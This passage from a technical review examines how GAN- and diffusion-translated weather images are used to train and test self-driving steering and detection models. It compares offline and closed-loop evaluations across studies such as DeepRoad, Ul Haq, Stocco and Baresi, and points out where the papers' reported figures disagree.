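The mixture raised the overall score by 1.39 points, but the largest gain was in clear weather, where no weather had to be imitated. At night, the simple filters alone did as well as the mixture. So the extra images may have helped mostly by adding variety.

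In another experiment, they trained detectors on clear images plus one other condition and tested each on real fog. Adding translated night images gave a score of 48.4, compared with 46.5 for translated fog. The same happened with real photographs, where adding snow gave 51.4 and adding fog gave only 44.6, the lowest of the four conditions. An image's usefulness in training is therefore a poor guide to whether it shows the right weather, since even real fog can be less useful than snow for training a detector to work in fog.

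Training can also tolerate some spoiled images, but in a test each one may count as a failure. Loiseau and colleagues inserted unusual objects, such as animals and furniture, into street scenes. When used for testing, 656 images that they had picked by hand for realism predicted real results better than the full set of 23,040, but the two sets worked about equally well for training.

The Volkswagen study used images translated by CycleGAN for both training and testing, and they clearly helped with training. Adding 3,511 translated night images to the training data more than doubled the detector's score on real night images, from 0.205 to 0.445. Adding only 150 translated images raised the score to 0.343, close to the 0.379 reached with 150 real ones. In testing, however, CycleGAN's images gave a car score twice that of real images, and the study could not determine how much of the difference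 was due to the translation.

### Driving the same route twice

To find out, a tester would need real and translated bad weather on the same road. The following design would separate translation error from the effect of the weather. It combines ideas from several of these studies, and no single paper sets it out in full:

1. Drive a route in clear weather, and then again in snow with the same camera in the same position.
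2. Use GPS to match each snowy frame to the clear frame from the same spot.
3. Translate the clear frames into snow with a GAN that has never seen this route.
4. Redraw the clear frames as clear ones with the same GAN, the control missing from the DeepRoad and TACTIC studies.
5. Drive the route a second time in clear weather, to measure how much the results vary with traffic and the car's exact position.
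6. Run the model on every set and compare its failures.

Suppose the model fails on 2% of frames in both clear drives, 5% of the redrawn frames, 12% of the translated frames and 9% of the real snowy frames. Translation then makes snow look worse than it is, since it suggests a rise of 10 percentage points instead of 7. The redrawn frames account for the extra 3 points, so the fault probably lies in the network's artefacts. (The numbers are invented.)

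Equal failure rates do not show that a model fails on the same frames. A model could fail on 100 of 1,000 matched frames in real snow and on 100 in translated snow. With one GAN, 70 frames might fail in both versions. With another, only 10 might, which is the overlap expected by chance. Both GANs give the same failure rate, but only the first would help an engineer find where the car will have trouble.

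Much of the data for this test already exists. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded fog, rain, snow and night in Switzerland and repeated every drive along the same route in clear weather. They matched the frames by GPS and labelled 4,006 images, about 1,000 for each of the four conditions. The training and test images come from separate areas, so a tester could train a GAN on snow images from one area and try it on images from another.

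The labels would also let a tester leave out objects that no person could have seen in the bad-weather images. Annotators first labelled each of these images on its own, then used the clear image and the video to fill in what they had not recognised. A mask records the areas they filled in. The translated images would need masks made the same way, because a GAN may hide different objects than real snow does.

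The drives in ACDC differ in more than weather and lighting. Other cars and pedestrians had moved between drives, so the comparison would work best for things that stay put, such as roads, buildings and signs. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera outside the windscreen in clear weather and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A difference between translated and real rain could therefore come from the windscreen.

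Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a weather GAN, although several teams have done parts of it. Shapiro and colleagues translated ACDC's clear images and had real images of the same places in adverse conditions, but used the translations only for training. Ruck and colleagues altered clear ACDC images to judge how realistic the results were, and warn that behaviour on synthetic images does not necessarily predict behaviour in real conditions. Loiseau and colleagues tested their networks on ACDC's real images, but their artificial images showed scenes from Cityscapes instead. Xu and colleagues made the redrawn images of step 4 by turning day photographs into night and back again, but used them as extra training data.

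Night would be the natural place to start because ACDC's camera was outside the windscreen in both drives, and because darkness caused the largest losses for every detector Mahin and colleagues tested.

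## Does a wrong answer on one image mean that the car would drive badly?

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that the car would drive badly, because a car can recover from one bad steering angle. A good score on separate images is even weaker evidence that it would drive well. In one comparison of three steering models, at least three quarters of the simulated drives that passed a test on fixed images failed when the model controlled the car.

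DeepRoad and TACTIC are offline tests. They run a steering model on recorded frames, so the angle it predicts doesn't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, usually in a simulator, so each angle affects what the camera records next.

### One large error and many small ones

A rough calculation shows that the same errors can produce different results in the two tests. Suppose a car travels at v = 8.3 m/s (30 km/h), its axles are L = 2.7 m apart, and its camera records 20 frames a second. If the front wheels are off by an angle δ, the car turns away from its proper course at v · tan(δ) / L radians per second.

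If the model errs by 12° on one frame and steers correctly on the next, the error lasts 0.05 seconds and turns the car by 1.9°, so the car starts to drift sideways at 27 cm per second. If the model straightens the car after half a second, the car ends up about 14 cm off course. DeepRoad would count that frame as an inconsistency at its 10° bound.

A second model errs by only 1°, but always to the left. The car keeps turning, so the drift d grows with the square of the time t:

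d = v² · tan(δ) · t² / (2L)

| Time | Frames | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 0.2 m |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 0.9 m |
| 3 seconds | 60 | 2.0 m |

A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so the drift takes it over the line in just under two seconds. DeepRoad would not report the error at any of its bounds. A well-trained model would probably correct the drift in time, but only if it had learned what the road looks like from the edge of the lane.

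The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If a model alternated between steering 12° too far left and 12° too far right from frame to frame, perhaps because of flicker, every frame would fail the test but the car would stay close to its course. DeepRoad and TACTIC use only the absolute difference between two angles, so they can't distinguish this jitter from a steady pull to one side. Averaging the signed differences over a few seconds would at least distinguish the two, without a simulator.

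### Two studies that disagree

In 2019, Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and closed-loop tests of two steering models, Autumn and Chauffeur, in the PreScan simulator. In the offline test, the simulator's autopilot drove while the model predicted a steering angle for each image. The model passed if its angles differed from the autopilot's by less than 2.5° on average. In the closed-loop test, the model drove the same scenario and passed if it stayed within about 1 m of the lane centre. The two tests gave different results in 44% of 50 scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur.

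In 2021, Ul Haq and colleagues added Komanda and used 90 scenarios, some with rain, snow or fog:

| Model | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

In one drive, every predicted steering angle was within 1° of the autopilot's, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors adding up.

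An offline failure was a reliable warning, since 74 of the 76 drives that failed offline also failed in the closed loop. But passing offline barely lowered the chance of failing in the closed loop, where 75% to 80% of the drives that passed offline failed, compared with 80% to 84% of all drives. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the offline test would be enough, but their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

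The offline limit may have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° because they calculated that an error of this size moves a car about 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car travels in a straight line that is 2.5° off course. But if the front wheels stay 2.5° off, the car keeps turning, and the formula above gives a drift of about 4 m. (This objection is not from the literature.) A stricter limit would have moved some drives from "passed offline only" to "failed both". Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but still leaves many disagreements.

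Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the 2019 comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and reached nearly the opposite result. They object that the autopilot and the steering model follow different paths, so the autopilot's angles are poor labels for what the model sees when it drives. They also object to averaging the error over a whole drive. If a model is off by 1° for 57 seconds and by 10° for the last three, its average error is about 1.5°, and it passes even though it drove off the road.

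Their test used a small radio-controlled car on an 11 m track, along with a simulated copy of both. They trained their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur and then corrupted the camera images with effects such as fog, blur and noise until the car left the track. For each failure, they examined only the 63 frames from the three seconds before it. They took the correct angle for each frame from the most similar training image of the same part of the track. Each row below covers 18 failures and 18 safe drives:

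| Setting | Model | Failures detected offline | False alarms | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Autumn | 16 | 0 | 94% |
| Simulator | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Physical car | Autumn | 16 | 4 | 83% |
| Physical car | Chauffeur | 18 | 5 | 86% |

When they averaged over whole drives instead, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures in the simulator and 9 of Chauffeur's. (Those are the counts in the paper's table. Its text implies 18 and 8.)

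Autumn's false alarms on the physical car came from differences in driving style. On one bend, the human driver steered at about 10° and the model at about 16°, and both took the bend safely. DeepRoad avoids this kind of false alarm because it compares a model's outputs with each other rather than with a human's steering.

Both studies can be right. Stocco and colleagues show that a model makes large errors shortly before it fails, but they had to let the car drive until it left the track to find those errors. DeepRoad's source images come from a person who drove well, so they include few views from the edge of the lane, where the car would be if a model were failing. The average error over such a recording can easily look harmless, as Ul Haq and colleagues found.

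In the 2023 study, all the failing drives had corrupted images and all the safe drives had clean ones, so it doesn't show whether offline errors can distinguish foggy drives that end in a failure from foggy drives that don't. Neither group mentions this limitation.

### Changing the scenery while the car drives

Neither study used a translation network to change the weather. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used one while the steering model drove in Udacity's simulator, which is separate from Udacity's recordings. Each simulated camera image passes through the translation network before it reaches the steering model, and the model's command then moves the car in the original simulator. Because the road's position is known in the simulator, the test can count collisions and lane departures. The tester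 no longer has to decide how many degrees of steering difference count as an error.

Baresi and colleagues tried three ways of changing the images with diffusion models:

- **Instruction-editing** takes the image and a command such as "change season to autumn", and may alter any part of the picture.
- **Inpainting** keeps the pixels of the road, which the simulator identifies, and redraws everything else from a text description.
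- **Inpainting with refinement** adds a second pass over the whole image so that the road and its new surroundings match. An outline of the edges in the original image guides this pass.

To check that the road hadn't changed, Baresi and colleagues used Lambertenghi and Stocco's segmentation score, which compares the area of the road in the original and new images. They discarded any new image that scored below 0.9 out of 1. They then showed people 108 pairs of images and asked if the road was the same in both. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs, of which the check had wrongly accepted 3 and wrongly rejected 16. The paper presents the 3 wrong acceptances as a 3% error rate, but people judged the road to have changed in only 23 pairs, so the check wrongly accepted 13% of the images it should have rejected.

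Diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, which was too slow to use during a drive, and they could draw consecutive frames very differently. Baresi and colleagues therefore used them only to make training examples for CycleGANs. They trained a separate CycleGAN on 2,000 image pairs for each combination of condition and strategy. A CycleGAN needs only 12.3 milliseconds per image, and it lengthened a test run by less than 2%. Its images should also flicker less, since it learns one fixed way to draw the scene, but Baresi and colleagues didn't measure consistency between frames.

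Four steering models drove in nine conditions, including night, dust storm and autumn. Over 108 simulations they left the lane or collided 600 times, compared with 31 times in the conditions built into the simulator. The strategies contributed very unequally. The failure counts below are sums of the paper's detailed results:

| Strategy | Images rejected by the road check | Failures |
|---|---|---|
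| Instruction-editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction-editing, which people rated as the least realistic of the three strategies. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of realism may mislead the models. Inpainting with refinement, the most realistic strategy, still caused about three times as many failures as the simulator's own conditions, so the method finds new failures.

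Baresi and colleagues included "sunny", "summer" and "afternoon" among the nine conditions because these three resemble the training images. They can serve as a rough control, like sunshine in TACTIC. They account for 69 of the 600 failures overall, but 22 of the 92 with refinement. Some failures therefore probably come from the redrawing itself, though Baresi and colleagues don't draw this inference.

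Retraining gave Baresi and colleagues better evidence than it gave DeepTest. After they also trained the steering models on the new images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average. The simulator renders those conditions without a diffusion model or GAN, so the steering models can't have improved just by learning to handle the artefacts.

A smaller trial used CARLA, a more detailed city simulator, and InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with lidar. InterFuser committed no infractions with the original images. With the altered ones, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. However, the CycleGAN redraws the whole image, so it could have changed the colour of some traffic lights. The check would miss this because it compares the area that each light covers, which stays the same if a red light turns green. Baresi and colleagues do not discuss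 this possibility.

### Making the simulator look like the training images

Translation can also do the opposite and remove failures caused by the artificial look of simulated images. Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, compared three translators for this purpose: CycleGAN, neural style transfer, and their own SAEVAE. Neural style transfer gradually adjusts an image until its texture matches that of a chosen picture.

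SAEVAE consists of two autoencoders. Amini and Nejati first train one of them, F_V, on images like those the steering models learned from, and then freeze it. The other autoencoder, F_S, learns to translate each simulator image x by minimising

L = ‖F_S(x) − x‖₁ + α · ‖F_V(F_S(x)) − F_S(x)‖₁.

The first term penalises changes to the image, and the second penalises a result that F_V rebuilds poorly because it looks unfamiliar. The weight α sets the balance between them. SAEVAE trains more stably than CycleGAN because it doesn't train against a discriminator.

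Four steering models drove on 100 random roads in the BeamNG simulator. The table shows how often, on average, at least half of the car left the lane during a drive:

| Model | No translator | SAEVAE | CycleGAN | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 2.10 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Chauffeur | 2.47 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2.60 |
| Dave2 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| Epoch | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.50 |

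SAEVAE cut the departures by 24% to 40%. The paper describes a reduction of up to 80% in the frequency and severity of failures, but that figure matches only the gain in the average distance from the lane's edge in Autumn. Style transfer made three of the four models worse. It also took 4.69 seconds per image, compared with 0.30 for CycleGAN and 0.05 for SAEVAE.

The translators ranked in a similar order in the offline results. The models' steering error was 0.245 on images of the kind they had trained on and 0.522 on the simulator's images. SAEVAE reduced the second figure to 0.364 and CycleGAN reduced it to 0.469, while style transfer left it unchanged.

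Translation also affected how well offline errors predicted departures from the lane. With SAEVAE, the correlation between the two rose by 0.87 for Autumn, 1.32 for Chauffeur and 0.29 for Epoch, but fell by 0.10 for Dave2. A correlation can't exceed 1, so Chauffeur's must have been −0.32 or lower before translation, meaning that larger offline errors went with fewer departures on the raw simulator images. This suggests that some of the disagreement between offline and closed-loop tests comes from using images that the model was not trained to handle.

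A test that finds fewer failures isn't necessarily more accurate, because a translator could also hide real weaknesses, for instance by making the lane markings clearer. Only a comparison with a real car could show which count is right, and Amini and Nejati couldn't make one. Even their "real-world" images for steering came from a dataset called Udacity Jungle, which they acknowledge is not from the real world.

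### Crash warnings from Stable Diffusion XL

A method may be described with a simulator but not tested in a closed loop. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) describes a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL then alters the virtual car's camera images. It can change the background, add snow or narrow the lane, and the steering should stay nearly the same each time. But the experiment used recorded drives from Udacity's simulator, some of which ended in a crash, so the altered images had no influence on where the car went.

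The experiment still bears on whether inconsistencies matter, because it treats each one as a warning of a crash:

| Method | Crashes predicted | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, snow | 141 of 196 (72%) | 72 of 480 (15.0%) | 66% |
| DeepRoad | 44 of 196 (22%) | 250 of 3,901 (6.4%) | 15% |

DeepRoad missed most of the crashes, but its warnings were about 3.5 times as common before crashes as in normal driving. An inconsistency therefore helps somewhat to predict how the car will drive.

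The comparison flatters the newer method. Precision, here the share of warnings that precede a crash, depends on how many safe cases the test includes, and DeepRoad faced eight times as many. At the same 15% rate, the snow test would have raised about 585 false alarms on DeepRoad's 3,901 safe cases, and its precision would have been 19%. (The paper does not make this adjustment, nor does it explain how it trained and ran DeepRoad.)

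### ORBIT's search for difficult scenes

Whereas TACTIC searches for difficult weather on a fixed road, ORBIT, which Attaoui and Pastore (2025) present in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, searches for difficult scenes with a fixed GAN. It chooses a camera position in a simulator, makes the image realistic with CycleGAN, and runs the network under test. The search favours images that differ from those already found and on which the network seems unreliable. ORBIT measures this difference by comparing image features instead of neuron coverage, which avoids one of TACTIC's weaknesses.

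ORBIT does not need correct answers. Attaoui and Pastore tried four substitutes for them: whether the network's output stays consistent when the image is flipped, how well the network withstands noise, how unusual its neuron outputs are, and how much its predictions vary when some neurons are switched off at random. The flipping check worked best, and retraining on the images it found improved the network as much as retraining on images from a search that used the correct answers.

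The tested network labels terrain in pictures of Mars and was not driving anything. An earlier version of the method, DESIGNATE, worked on city streets but needed the simulator to label every pixel. Under the flipping rule, a steering model would have to give the opposite angle for a mirrored road. The rule would also have to allow for traffic, because mirroring puts the car on the wrong side of the road.

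### Translated snow on a dry road

Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow, the two conditions that DeepRoad was built to test. A slippery road may require a different steering angle, so they didn't assume the original one would still be correct. Their simulator would also have given the car the grip of a dry road even when the camera images showed snow.

In a closed-loop test, a tester could avoid this problem by lowering the friction in the simulator and having the network add matching snow to the images. The correct angle might change, but that wouldn't matter, because the tester would only check whether the car stays on the road and avoids collisions. None of the closed-loop studies above changes friction and images together. Data from other sensors would also need to match the weather. In the CARLA trial, InterFuser's lidar data stayed the same while the camera images changed, but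 heavy rain would affect both.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) studied the separate problem of whether a simulated failure would happen to a physical car, using a 1:16 scale car and its simulated copy. The two cars' paths differed significantly, although their steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable. Across 642 simulations with altered images, corruptions such as blur and noise caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in the simulator. Adversarial examples did less harm on the physical car.

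Translated weather could resemble either a corruption or an adversarial example. Ordinary translated fog is closer to a corruption, so a simulator might understate the danger. Images that a search selects for their effect on the model, like TACTIC's, are closer to adversarial examples, so a simulator might exaggerate the danger.
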